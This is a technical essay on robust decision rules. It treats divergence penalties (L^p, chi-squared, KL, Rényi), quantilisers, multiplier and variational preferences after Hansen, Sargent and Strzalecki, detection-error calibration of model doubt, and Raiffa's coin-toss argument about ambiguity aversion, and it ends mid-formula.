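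### Root-mean-square error and the chi-squared divergence

With p = 2, the probability of each option above the threshold b is proportional to ν(x)(U(x) − b). If b = 0.5, A's utility exceeds b by 1.5 and B's by 0.5, while C's falls below it, so the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The corresponding ε is the root mean square of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which is about 0.91. The decision-maker chooses A for certain if ε is at most 0.577, mixes A and B if ε is between 0.577 and 1.291, and mixes all three options above that.

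The penalty is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines, in the notation used here, as

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x)²/ν(x) − 1.

The sum is the square of ‖w‖_2, so the L² penalty is ε√(1 + χ²(μ‖ν)). *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) includes the same expression as one term in an upper bound on the true reward a language model loses when it selects its responses using an imperfect reward estimate.

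Someone who has fitted the estimate to data drawn from ν would naturally express their belief about its accuracy as a root-mean-square error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a reward estimate by its expected squared error under the reference distribution, and note that standard training already reduces this error. They grant that a tighter measure may exist, in which case their limits are too cautious. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) multiplies the expected squared error under ν by 1 + 2χ² to carry the accuracy over to another distribution. That paper defines χ² with a factor of ½, so the multiplier equals 1 + χ² in the definition above.

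One can also subtract λχ²(μ‖ν) directly, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum again has the form ν(x) max(U(x) − b, 0), and λ = 1/3 gives the same probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At that value, the penalty is the squared penalty from the earlier triangle example with k = 1, because χ² is three times the sum of squared differences between μ and ν when ν is uniform over three options.

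The two penalties lead to the same choice but guard against different errors, so a decision-maker's choice of distribution does not reveal which errors she fears, even when her utility estimates are known. The L² ball guarantees 0.5, whereas the direct penalty has a value of 1.458. Like the KL adversary, the direct penalty's adversary must offset cuts in some utilities with rises in others, because the penalty is zero at ν. He must keep the average overestimate plus 1/(4λ) times the variance of the error at or below zero, provided that no option's error is more than 2λ below the average error.

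### A limit on the largest error

With p = ∞, the exponent q is 1, and ‖w‖_1 is the sum of the probabilities in μ, which is always 1. The adversary lowers the utility of every option by ε, so the worst case is μ(U) − ε for every distribution that ν allows, and the penalty never affects the choice. The decision-maker picks the best option that ν can select, and randomising is optimal only between options that tie for best.

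The table gives the best probabilities of A, B and C, and the guarantee, for two values of ε.

| p | Probabilities, ε = 0.913 | Guarantee | Probabilities, ε = 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.131 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0.516, 0.333, 0.151 | −0.826 |
| 4 | 0.995, 0.005, 0 | 0.799 | 0.810, 0.182, 0.008 | −0.548 |
| ∞ | 1, 0, 0 | 1.087 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

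For a given error, the L^p norm rises with p, so a ball of fixed radius shrinks as p grows. The rows therefore allow for different amounts of doubt, and the guarantees improve partly because a larger p allows for less.

The difference matters most for good options that are rare under ν. The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers a Sudoku that a machine can solve, though not in the way a person would, so its imitation of human play will rarely produce a solution. Suppose that ν solves the puzzle one time in a thousand, a solution is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and ε is 0.01. If ε limits the average error, solutions could be worth −9, and the decision-maker does best to keep ν and usually fail. If ε limits the root-mean-square error, solutions are worth at least 0.684, and she should solve the puzzle every time. But solutions are then a thousand times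 as likely as under ν, so little of the imitation is left. Only the limit on average error, the L¹ belief, leads to a penalty that depends solely on the highest ratio.

### Which options drop out

The softmax gives positive probability to every option that ν allows, because the KL penalty is infinitely steep where a probability reaches zero. For finite p above 1, the L^p penalty is flat there, so it doesn't offset a poor option's low utility, and options with utility at or below b get zero probability.

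| Belief about the error | Penalty | Factor that multiplies ν(x), before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average size at most ε | ε × largest ratio μ(x)/ν(x) | 1 above b, 0 below |
| Root mean square at most ε | ε√(1 + χ²) | U(x) − b above b, 0 below |
| KL's exponential condition | (1/β) KL | exp(βU(x)) |
| Largest size at most ε | ε, whatever μ is | 0 except for the best options |

However, an L^p rule does not always drop options. As ε grows, b falls, and once b is below the lowest utility, the rule gives every option positive probability. In the running example with p = 2, this happens when ε exceeds 1.291.

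### The place of KL among the α-divergences

The KL penalty is a limit of the penalties from L^p balls, though no finite p gives it exactly. Subtracting a constant from a penalty does not change the choice, and if ε = p/β, then (p/β)(‖w‖_q − 1) approaches (1/β) KL(μ‖ν) as p grows. The threshold b falls at the same time, and the power of U(x) − b becomes an exponential. At β = 1 and p = 100, the odds of A against B are about 2.69 to 1, compared with 2.718 to 1 under the softmax. A ball with a very high p and a very large radius thus acts like a KL penalty, but if the radius stays fixed, a high p acts like no penalty.

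The α-divergences put KL and chi-squared on one scale. For two distributions over options, the formula that Brekelmans and colleagues use becomes

D_α = (Σ ν(x) w(x)^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)).

At α = 2 this is half the chi-squared divergence, and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(μ‖ν). The sum is the qth power of the L^q norm of w, with q = α. For α above 1, the best distribution is therefore again ν(x) times the amount by which utility exceeds a threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Options can get zero probability when α is above 1, but not when α is between 0 and 1, because the penalty then falls at an unlimited rate as an option's probability first rises from zero, as it does under KL.

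In the two-action example from Brekelmans and colleagues, the weaker action has a probability of 0.047 under the KL penalty at β = 10. At α = 3, its probability is zero. The choice is then the same as without a penalty, but the adversary still changes the rewards, so the guaranteed value differs from the estimate.

Hsu and colleagues use the closely related Tsallis divergences to move between the exponential factor of KL and the linear factor of chi-squared. They set α separately for each prompt, based on how the estimated rewards are distributed near their maximum.

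The Rényi divergence of order q, the subject of the Sudoku post, is q/(q − 1) times the logarithm of ‖w‖_q. As the order approaches 1, it becomes KL. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the optimum under that penalty is a quantiliser. Penalties of orders in between select from the same distributions as the corresponding L^p balls. But subtracting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 does not generally give a concave objective. For instance, at infinite order, a mixture between A and the even mixture of A and B scores below the weighted average of their two scores. When the objective isn't concave, it can't be written as a worst case over utility functions, even though the best distribution is also optimal for some L^p ball.

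### Rules that maximise over a restricted set

A quantiliser can also be understood without an adversary, as maximising expected utility over the distributions in which no option is more than 1/s times as likely as under ν. In a post, Diffractor asks which other rules are equivalent to maximising expected utility over a restricted set of distributions.

Take any rule that receives a utility function f and makes a choice, and let Q(f) be the expected value of f under that choice. The post's "Crappy Optimizer Theorem" relies on four conditions:

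- adding a constant c to f adds c to Q(f);
- multiplying f by a number a ≥ 0 multiplies Q(f) by a;
- Q(f + g) is at most Q(f) + Q(g);
- if f is never positive, neither is Q(f).

If all four hold, there is a closed convex set of distributions such that, for every f, Q(f) is the highest expected value of f over that set. Conversely, any Q defined this way satisfies all four.

This is because the conditions on multiples and sums make Q a convex function of f, equal to the maximum of a family of linear functions. The last two conditions imply that raising f cannot lower Q(f), so the linear functions have no negative weights. The condition on constants makes the weights add up to 1, so each linear function is the expected value under some distribution. The construction mirrors the one for infrafunctions, with the roles of distributions and utility functions swapped.

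The softmax violates the condition on multiples. In the running example at β = 1, its expected utility is 1.575. If all utilities double, the softmax becomes more selective and its expected utility rises to 3.702 instead of doubling to 3.150. It therefore also violates the condition on sums when f and g both equal U. A quantiliser with a fixed fraction satisfies the condition on multiples, because doubling the utilities leaves the order of the options unchanged. A decision-maker with a fixed ε violates it. At ε = 1/2 she mixes A and B in the running example, but she chooses A if the utilities double while ε stays at 1/2.

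The post warns against reading too much into the theorem and suggests looking for the condition that a given rule breaks. The softmax fails because its penalty on divergence has a fixed weight. Suppose the decision-maker instead maximises expected utility while keeping KL(μ‖ν) at or below 0.266. She chooses the same probabilities as the softmax at β = 1 and keeps them when the utilities double, so her rule satisfies all four conditions.

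## Ambiguity about probabilities and the entropy-penalised worst case

In Ellsberg's urn the bettor knows what each prize is worth, so an adversary can hurt her only by changing the probabilities. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, he can pick any distribution in a fixed set without penalty. In 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed instead a penalty that grows as he moves away from the decision-maker's best guess.

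### Multiplier preferences

Let q be the decision-maker's best guess at the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Call it the reference model, and let θ be a positive number. An act f gives her utility u(f(s)) in state s, and its value is

V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + θ KL(p‖q)].

This formula defines multiplier preferences. The adversary chooses p to minimise the total in brackets. Moving p towards bad states lowers the first term and raises the second, so he stops where a further move would raise the second by more than it lowers the first. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the degree of trust in q. With an infinite θ, the rule is expected utility under q. As θ goes to 0, the value falls to the lowest utility in any state that has positive probability under q.

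The softmax derivation carries over, with −1/θ in place of β, and gives the minimum in closed form. Let

Z = Σ q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ), p*(s) = q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ) / Z.

Then, for any p,

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + θ KL(p‖q) = −θ log Z + θ KL(p‖p*).

The last term is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the worst-case model, and

V(f) = −θ log Σ q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ).

This is Ortega and Lee's soft minimum. Hansen and Sargent call the change from q to p* exponential tilting. If one state is worse than another by θ units of utility, tilting multiplies the odds of the worse state relative to the better one by e.

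Suppose a bet is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, with q = 0.5 and θ = 1. The average of exp(−1) and exp(0) is 0.684, and minus its logarithm is 0.380. The worst-case probability of winning is 0.368/1.368 = 0.269. The value of 0.380 is therefore an expected utility of 0.269 plus a penalty of 0.111.

| θ | Worst-case probability of winning | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
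| 5 | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.283 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

For large θ, the value is close to the mean of utility minus its variance divided by 2θ. At θ = 5 this gives 0.5 − 0.25/10 = 0.475. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* notes that the formula is exact when utility is normally distributed. Financial mathematicians calculate the same value for money instead of utility, reverse its sign and call it the entropic risk measure.

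### The bound for other models

Since V(f) is a minimum, the expected utility of f under any distribution p is at least V(f) − θ KL(p‖q). This floor drops as p gets further from the decision-maker's own model, q. Suppose the true probability of winning the bet is 0.4, which has a KL divergence of 0.020 from q. At θ = 1 the floor is 0.360. If the true probability is 0.1, the divergence is 0.368 and the floor is only 0.012.

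QuantEcon points out that a lower θ makes the floor less informative near q and more informative far from it. At θ = 0.5, the floor for a true probability of 0.4 is 0.273, well below the 0.360 at θ = 1. For a true probability of 0.1, it is 0.099, almost equal to the actual expected utility.

The worst-case model depends on the act and on the utilities, so a person who considers two different bets on the same urn uses a different worst case for each. For this reason, the worst-case model is not a belief about the urn. Hansen and Sargent still recommend inspecting it, because it shows which errors in q would do the most damage.

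### A price on KL and a limit on KL

Hansen and Sargent also considered an adversary who faces no penalty but must keep KL(p‖q) at or below a limit η. They call the resulting rule constraint preferences. It is a case of maxmin expected utility, because the distributions within the limit form a fixed convex set. The worst case is again an exponential tilt of q, but the parameter that replaces θ now depends on the act and is chosen so that KL(p‖q) = η.

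For the bet above, a limit of η = 0.111 leads to the same worst-case probability as a penalty with θ = 1. The value under the limit is lower, 0.269 instead of 0.380, because no penalty is added back. If we keep θ and η fixed and change what winning is worth, the two rules no longer give the same worst-case probability.

| Utility of winning | Worst-case probability, price θ = 1 | Value | Worst-case probability, limit η = 0.111 | Value |
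|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.049 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.675 | 0.269 | 1.076 |

Under a limit on KL divergence, the adversary shifts the probabilities just as far for a small stake as for a large one. Under a KL penalty, he barely shifts them for small stakes and shifts them much further for large ones. A person who faces the penalty therefore prefers the smallest bet to a sure utility of 0.04, while a person who faces the limit refuses it. When the choice is between the largest bet and a sure utility of 0.8, the person who faces the penalty takes the sure utility and the person who faces the limit takes the bet. Under the penalty, an even bet is worth less than θ log 2 (0.693 here) however large the prize, because the adversary can make the person certain to lose by incurring a penalty of that amount. Someone who thinks a large enough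 prize should justify an uncertain bet will find this hard to accept.

Still, the penalty and the limit often lead to the same choice. Suppose the available acts form a convex set, as when an investor can hold any combination of assets and her utility is concave. Let f* be the best act under the penalty, let p* be its worst-case model, and set the limit η to KL(p*‖q). Then f* is also a best act under the limit. Convexity ensures a saddle point, so no available act has a higher expected utility than f* under p*, which also makes f* the best choice for somebody who simply believes p*. And p* is the worst distribution for f* within the limit, because a distribution with a lower expected utility and no higher KL divergence from q would also be worse than p* under the penalty. Therefore no act can guarantee more than f* does within the limit.

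This argument fails when the menu consists of separate acts. Suppose the choice is between the original bet and a sure utility of 0.35. With a penalty weight of θ = 1, the bet is worth 0.380, so it is the better choice. Under the matching limit of 0.111 on the KL divergence, the bet is worth only 0.269, and the sure utility is better.

QuantEcon works through an example with two equally likely states, in which a consumer has log utility and consumes 3 units in the good state and 1 in the bad one. With a penalty of θ = 2 or an entropy limit of η = 0.036, the worst-case probability of the good state is 0.366. At this point, a consumer following either rule would exchange a unit in the good state for 0.192 units in the bad state, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would want 0.333. The first two consumers would therefore pay the same prices for assets, so asset prices can't be used to tell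 which of the two rules people follow. But these consumers disagree about how much uncertainty lowers the value of the whole plan. The one with the penalty considers it as good as a sure consumption of 1.61, and the one with the limit 1.50, compared with 1.73 for the expected-utility maximiser.

The entropy limit also produces a kink where consumption is the same in both states. The worst-case probability of the first state jumps from below one half to above it when that state becomes the worse one. A consumer who starts from certainty will therefore refuse small bets in either direction unless the odds are well in her favour. Applied economists mostly use the entropy penalty instead, which Strzalecki attributes to its tractability.

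### The variational family

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put all these rules in one class. A variational preference ranks acts by

V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + c(p)],

where c(p) is the adversary's cost of using p. The cost function must be convex, must not jump upwards at a limit, and must be zero for at least one distribution.

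| Rule | Cost c(p) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 at q, infinite elsewhere |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0 inside a closed convex set, infinite outside it |
| Constraint preferences | 0 if KL(p‖q) ≤ η, infinite otherwise |
| Multiplier preferences | θ KL(p‖q) |

Mixing two acts with a constant act never changes their ranking under maxmin, but it can under variational preferences. These require only that, for a given proportion, the ranking doesn't depend on which constant act one mixes in. In the table with θ = 1, for example, a sure 0.8 ranks above the bet worth 4 if it wins. Mixing one part of each with three parts of an act worth 0 in every state gives a sure 0.2 and the bet worth 1 if it wins. The bet now ranks higher, with a value of 0.380. The weaker axiom permits this reversal because the size of the stakes has changed.

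These axioms do not determine the cost function, as Hansen and Sargent stress. Strzalecki showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle gives KL. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, their ranking must not depend on what those common outcomes are. When at least three separate events matter to the decision-maker, she has multiplier preferences if and only if her preferences satisfy the variational axioms (with a continuity condition if there are infinitely many states) and the sure-thing principle.

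KL divergence appears nowhere in the axioms, so it is worth seeing how it gets in. The variational axioms and the sure-thing principle together imply that she ranks acts by

Σ q(s) φ(u(f(s)))

for some increasing, concave function φ. Economists call this second-order expected utility. The variational formula also implies that adding the same constant k to the utility in every state never changes a ranking. For that to hold, φ(x + k) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of φ(x) for every k. Only straight lines and negative exponentials, −exp(−x/θ), have this property among increasing, concave functions. A straight line gives expected utility, and the exponential gives the closed form derived above. Any other measure of statistical distance breaks the sure-thing principle.

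Strzalecki's theorem also shows how far choices identify the parameters. The reference model q is unique. If we double all the utilities, we must also double θ, so we can interpret a value of θ only after fixing the unit of utility.

### Telling doubt from risk aversion

An act is purely subjective if it gives a definite prize in each state, like a bet on Urn I. Multiplier preferences rank such acts by the q-average of −exp(−u/θ), which is an ordinary expected utility with probabilities q and a utility function more concave than u. Strzalecki notes that several authors observed this before him, beginning with Jacobson in 1973.

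Ann and Bob both bet on Urn I. Ann measures utility in units of $100, is neutral towards known risks, and doubts her probabilities with θ = 1. Bob does not doubt his, and his utility function is −exp(−money/$100). Each would pay up to $38 for the bet on red, and they also value every other bet on the urn equally, so no amount of data on these bets could show which of them doubts the probabilities.

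Ann and Bob value the bet on Urn II differently. The bet gives a lottery with known odds in every state, so changing the probabilities of the states doesn't affect Ann's expected utility, and she pays $50. Bob dislikes the spread of outcomes itself and pays $38 again, so only Ann shows Ellsberg's pattern. Strzalecki uses this difference to measure θ. The price a person would pay for the bet on Urn II gives the curvature of u, and the further discount for Urn I gives θ. If someone pays $50 for the Urn II bet and $45 for the Urn I bet, θ is about 2.5 in units of $100. He also shows that two subjective sources of uncertainty can replace the objective lotteries if the person trusts her model of one more than her model of the other.

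The separation depends on which probabilities the analyst counts as known. Ellsberg's 1961 paper has a second example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If the states are the three colours, all four bets are purely subjective. The first preference then requires q to make red more likely than black, and the second requires the opposite, so multiplier preferences cannot explain both. They can explain both if the analyst instead takes the states to be the possible contents of the urn, and treats the chance of drawing each colour from a given urn as known. Suppose the urn contains either 0 or 60 black balls, with equal probability under q, and θ = 1. The bet on red is then worth 0.333 and the bet on black 0.279, while "black or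 yellow" is worth 0.667 and "red or yellow" 0.612.

### Two uses of KL divergence

A KL penalty on a distribution over options and one on a model of events describe different situations, but they lead to formulas that differ only in the sign of β.

| | Penalty on the decision-maker | Penalty on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution | She chooses μ, over options | He chooses p, over events |
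| What the penalty discourages | Departures from the reference distribution ν | Departures from the reference model q |
| Chosen distribution, before rescaling | ν(x) exp(βU(x)) | q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ) |
| Value | (1/β) log of the ν-average of exp(βU) | −θ log of the q-average of exp(−u/θ) |
| Concave in | μ | the list of utilities that an act gives across the states |
| Reward for her own randomising | Yes, since the objective is strictly concave in μ | Depends on whether the coin lands before or after the event |

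The value in the left column is at least the average utility under ν, because the decision-maker shifts probability towards good options, while the value in the right column is at most the average under q, because the adversary shifts probability towards bad events. The value in the right column is convex in q, as QuantEcon notes. At θ = 1, certain victory is worth 1 and certain defeat 0, but an even chance of the two is worth only 0.380. If the adversary could distort the odds of the decision-maker's own coin in this way, randomising would hurt her. So an argument for randomised choice that relies on the left column does not apply to the right one.

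### Choosing θ

Macroeconomists ran into the identification problem in share-price data. Shares have earned so much more than safe bonds that standard models can explain the gap only with extreme risk aversion. According to QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, Thomas Tallarini fitted the returns on both shares and bonds in 2000, but needed a risk-aversion coefficient γ of about 50 when he modelled the logarithm of consumption as a random walk with drift. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found coefficients that high in people's insurance deductibles, portfolios or wages.

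Tallarini's consumer ranks consumption plans exactly as a consumer with multiplier preferences and ordinary logarithmic utility does, if

θ = 1/((1 − δ)(γ − 1)),

where δ is the factor by which the consumer discounts the next quarter. For δ = 0.995 and γ = 50, θ is about 4.1. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, therefore reinterpret γ as a measure of doubt about the model of consumption growth. On this reading, Lucas's evidence from familiar risks doesn't bear on it. But since the two consumers make the same choices among these plans, data on consumption and returns can't show that doubt is the right reading. The case for it has to come from whether the implied amount of doubt is reasonable.

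Barillas and colleagues judge this by how hard the worst-case model would be to detect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a value of θ and compute the worst-case model.
2. Suppose that one of the two models, q or the worst case, generated a data record as long as the real one, and use a likelihood-ratio test to guess which.
3. Average the probabilities of a wrong guess under the two models. This is the detection-error probability.
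4. Adjust θ until this probability reaches a chosen level.

A detection-error probability of 0.5 means that the data are no help in telling the models apart, and one near 0 means that the consumer fears a model she could almost certainly have ruled out using her own data.

QuantEcon reports a calibration for quarterly US consumption growth from 1948 to 2006, with a target detection-error probability of 0.05. Growth has a mean of 0.495% and a standard deviation of 0.505%. The worst-case model keeps the standard deviation and lowers the mean to 0.341%. According to QuantEcon, it appears to fit the histogram of past growth nearly as well as the original model.

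In a model of this kind, if the worst case lowers the mean by w standard deviations and there are T independent observations, the detection-error probability is Φ(−w√T/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 235 quarters, an error probability of 5% corresponds to w = 0.215 and a mean of 0.387%. The plotted mean of 0.341% corresponds to w = 0.305 and an error probability of about 1%, so the plotted worst case seems harsher than the stated target.

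In the random-walk case, w is γ − 1 times the standard deviation of growth. Tallarini's γ of 50 therefore means a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation, from roughly 2% annual growth to 1.5%, which corresponds to an error probability of about 3%. This sounds much less extreme than a risk aversion of 50. But a consumer who ran the test on the full record would pick the right model 97 times in 100, so this is still a good deal of doubt for her to have.

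The method makes doubts comparable across models, whereas the same θ can stand for a small doubt in one model and a large one in another. According to Barillas and colleagues, Tallarini's two models of consumption growth lead to virtually identical asset prices once both have the same detection-error probability. They also conclude that the prices contain information about the benefit of removing model uncertainty, not about the benefit of smoothing consumption, which Lucas had asked about.

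But detectability depends on the models and the sample, not on anyone's attitude. With four times as much data, the same error probability allows only half the shift in the mean, whether or not people have become more confident. Strzalecki calls the method heuristic and suggests comparing its results with values of θ measured from people's choices between urns.

### Doubting the models or their weights

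So far q has been a single model. A forecaster usually has several, each with a probability, or weight, and may doubt the weights or doubt that any of the models is right. Hansen and Sargent call the second doubt misspecification, to distinguish it from ambiguity about the weights. In their formulation, the adversary can distort both the weights and the models, with a separate penalty for each.

Suppose the bet has a 0.7 chance of winning under one model and a 0.3 chance under the other, and each model has a weight of one half. The average chance is 0.5, as before. The table gives the value of the bet when each penalty coefficient that applies is 1.

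| What the adversary can distort | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| The weights on the two models | 0.480 |
| The probabilities within each model | 0.397 |
| Both | 0.380 |

Doubt about the weights lowers the value only slightly here, because the models' expected utilities, 0.7 and 0.3, are closer together than the outcomes 1 and 0. When the two penalties have equal coefficients, they combine into a single penalty on the KL divergence of the joint distribution of models and outcomes. The value is then 0.380, the same as for a single model with q = 0.5, and the two kinds of doubt are no longer distinguished. Hansen and Sargent consider equal coefficients too restrictive for many problems.

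In 2025, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors supplied axioms for both kinds of doubt. As Hansen and Sargent describe the theory, a person has two rankings of acts. Her "mental" ranking puts one act above another only if it is better under every model on her list, after allowing for misspecification, so it leaves many pairs unranked. She acts on her "behavioural" ranking, which ranks the remaining pairs cautiously. If she ignores the weights in the example and uses the worse of the two models, the bet is worth only 0.210.

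Giacomo Lanzani, also in 2025, kept the weights and studied how doubt about the models changes with experience. His decision-maker uses the criterion in the third row of the table. She updates the weights by Bayes' rule and becomes more worried about misspecification when her models fit the data badly. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, illustrate this with a central bank that can fix its exchange rate or let it float. When the bank's forecasts fail under the float, it grows cautious and fixes the rate. The calm that follows restores its confidence in the models, so it floats the rate again. The cycle can go on indefinitely and damages the bank's credibility.

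To remove such cycles, Fudenberg and Mudekereza add a second charge to the adversary's bill. He now minimises

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + θ KL(p‖q) + ρ H(p),

where s runs over the outcomes of an act, q gives their probabilities for that act, and H is Shannon entropy. If ρ is positive, he pays more for spreading probability over many outcomes, so he prefers worst cases that are concentrated and easy to describe. For ρ below θ, the solution is proportional to

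q(s)^(θ/(θ − ρ)) exp(−u(f(s))/(θ − ρ)).

Above that level he puts all the probability on one outcome, and raising ρ further has no effect on choices.

The entropy penalty tends to favour safe acts. The adversary can make a risky act look bad with a concentrated distribution, but he has no reason to concentrate the distribution for an act that is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose θ = 1, the risky act is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and the safe act is worth 0.55 after either of two equally likely outcomes. At ρ = 0 the risky act has the higher value, 0.584 against 0.55. At ρ = 0.95 the safe act does, 1.208 against 1.202. Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that in a repeated choice between a safe and a risky act, a large enough ρ ends the cycles, and behaviour settles on one of the two.

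Those last values are higher than 1, the best utility that either act can give, so the value that the rule assigns to an act is no longer a floor on its expected utility. The value also depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the safe act's two outcomes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of one half each, its value at ρ = 0.95 falls from 1.208 to 0.560, although the act still gives 0.55 for certain. Fudenberg and Mudekereza use this sensitivity to explain why investors avoid foreign shares whose losses fall in a few memorable scenarios. That explanation may be right, but the sensitivity is a defect for someone who wants to choose well, and the KL penalty alone does not have it.

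## When tossing a coin protects against ambiguity

Ellsberg noticed that a bettor who could choose the colour as well as the urn might use a coin to do so. In a reply the same year, 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into an objection to ambiguity aversion. Suppose the bettor may bet on either colour from Urn I, whose contents she does not know. She tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If r of the 100 balls are red, she wins with probability

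½ · r/100 + ½ · (100 − r)/100 = ½.

The number r drops out, so the toss gives her the same chance as a bet on Urn II, and she has no reason to pay extra for known odds. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthen the argument with a known urn that wins only 49% of the time. Anyone who bets on it could have had a 50% chance of winning by tossing a coin to choose a bet on the unknown urn.

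### State by state or bet by bet

Raiffa's calculation takes the colour of the ball as given and averages over the coin. If the ball is red, a maxmin bettor wins on heads, and if it is black, she wins on tails. Her chance of winning is ½ in both cases, so the toss is worth 0.5 under every distribution in her set.

One can also assess the worst case separately for each result of the coin toss. If the bettor thinks that Urn I holds between 40 and 60 red balls, she values the bet on red that follows heads at 0.4, and the bet on black that follows tails at 0.4 too. The average is 0.4, no better than betting on either colour without the coin.

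Write E_p(f) for the expected utility of act f under the distribution p, and suppose a random device selects act f_i with probability α_i. The two values are

min over p of Σ α_i E_p(f_i) and Σ α_i min over p of E_p(f_i).

The first value is never smaller than the second, because the second lets the adversary pick a different p for each act. Saito (2011) calls the first way of judging a toss state-wise and the second support-wise in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*. Raiffa's argument depends on judging the toss state by state.

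### What the adversary knows when the coin lands

The two values come from different games. In the first, the adversary fills the urn without knowing how the coin lands, and she wins half the time whatever he puts in. In the second, he sees the coin before filling the urn. He puts in 40 red balls after heads and 60 after tails, so she wins only 40% of the time.

The coin toss protects the bettor as long as the person filling the urn doesn't know the result, even if he fills it after the toss. Once the contents are fixed, it also makes no difference when someone draws the ball. In Ellsberg's example the urn is full before the bettor tosses a coin, so her chance of winning is one half. The coin guarantees her that chance but not the $100, since she still ends up with a bet on one colour, which may lose.

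The same test applies to an adversary who picks utility functions. In the earlier sections, he knew the distribution μ but not which option would be drawn. At a saddle point, it doesn't matter whether he or the decision-maker moves first, but it does matter whether he moves before or after the draw. If he moves after it, the score of μ becomes the average, under μ, of each option's worst utility. That average is linear in μ, so some pure choice is at least as good as any mixture.

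Under the KL penalty, choosing option x with certainty has a worst-case utility of U(x) − (1/β) log(1/ν(x)). If A, B and C have estimated utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the reference distribution ν is uniform and β = 1, each option's worst-case utility is log 3 ≈ 1.099 below its estimated utility.

| Choice | Adversary knows only μ | Adversary sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.901 | 0.901 |
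| Softmax | 1.309 | 0.477 |
| Reference distribution | 1 | −0.099 |

The difference between the two columns is 1/β times the Shannon entropy of μ, which is zero for a pure choice and 0.832 for the softmax. The entropy is the only curved part of the KL-penalised objective, so randomising helps under that objective only because the adversary cannot see the draw.

If the danger is that the estimates were wrong from the start, the first column applies, because a draw cannot change what the options were already worth. It does not apply when a buyer picks a supplier at random and then negotiates a price, because the supplier knows it has been picked and can raise the price.

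### Tossing before or after the state occurs

The usual formal definition of ambiguity aversion uses a different kind of mixture from Raiffa's. According to the uncertainty-aversion axiom, which David Schmeidler proposed and Gilboa and Schmeidler used for maxmin, if acts f and g are equally good, then the mixture αf + (1 − α)g is at least as good as either. This mixture is an act that, in each state s, gives f(s) with probability α and g(s) with probability 1 − α, so the random device operates after the state has occurred. An even mixture of the two bets on Urn I gives an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn, so no ambiguity remains.

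Economists call this ex-post randomisation. Raiffa's bettor randomises ex ante, since she tosses the coin first and then holds an ambiguous bet. Raiffa's conclusion follows from the axiom only with a further assumption, called reversal of order, which Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann made in 1963. Under this assumption, a lottery over acts is exactly as good as the act that runs the same lottery in every state. Saito points out that a theory with this assumption cannot describe a person who values a toss after the draw but not before it.

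*Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2016) shows that a dynamically consistent person, whose later preferences agree with her earlier plans, must be indifferent to ex-ante randomising. Whichever side comes up, the bettor will hold a bet that she values at 0.4, so if she judges the toss by how she will value the bet afterwards, the toss is also worth 0.4 to her. She may still strictly prefer some ex-post mixtures. Someone who does value the toss beforehand may want to toss again once the coin has landed.

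Many theories of ambiguity aversion rank only acts, not lotteries over acts, so they don't address the question. Kuzmics and colleagues explain that whether these theories allow a 49% bet then depends on the menu. If an experimenter offers "bet by coin toss" as an option and will carry it out, it is an act like any other, and it beats the 49% bet in every state. A theory is monotone if it rules out an act whenever the menu contains another that is better in every state, so no monotone theory can then allow the 49% bet. If the coin-toss option is not on the menu, the same theories allow the 49% bet.

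Christoph Kuzmics drew a more general conclusion in 2017 from Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. If a person with monotone preferences can randomise freely and commit to the result, none of her choices will conflict with expected utility. In the urn example, the toss is also a best choice for somebody who is sure that red and black are equally likely, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot detect ambiguity aversion.

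### How much the coin is worth in theory

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler published in 1989, replaces probabilities with a capacity v. This gives each event a number from 0 to 1, but the numbers for red and black need not add up to 1. A bet that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise is worth v of that event. The ambiguity-averse version requires a convex capacity, which satisfies

v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E or F) + v(E and F)

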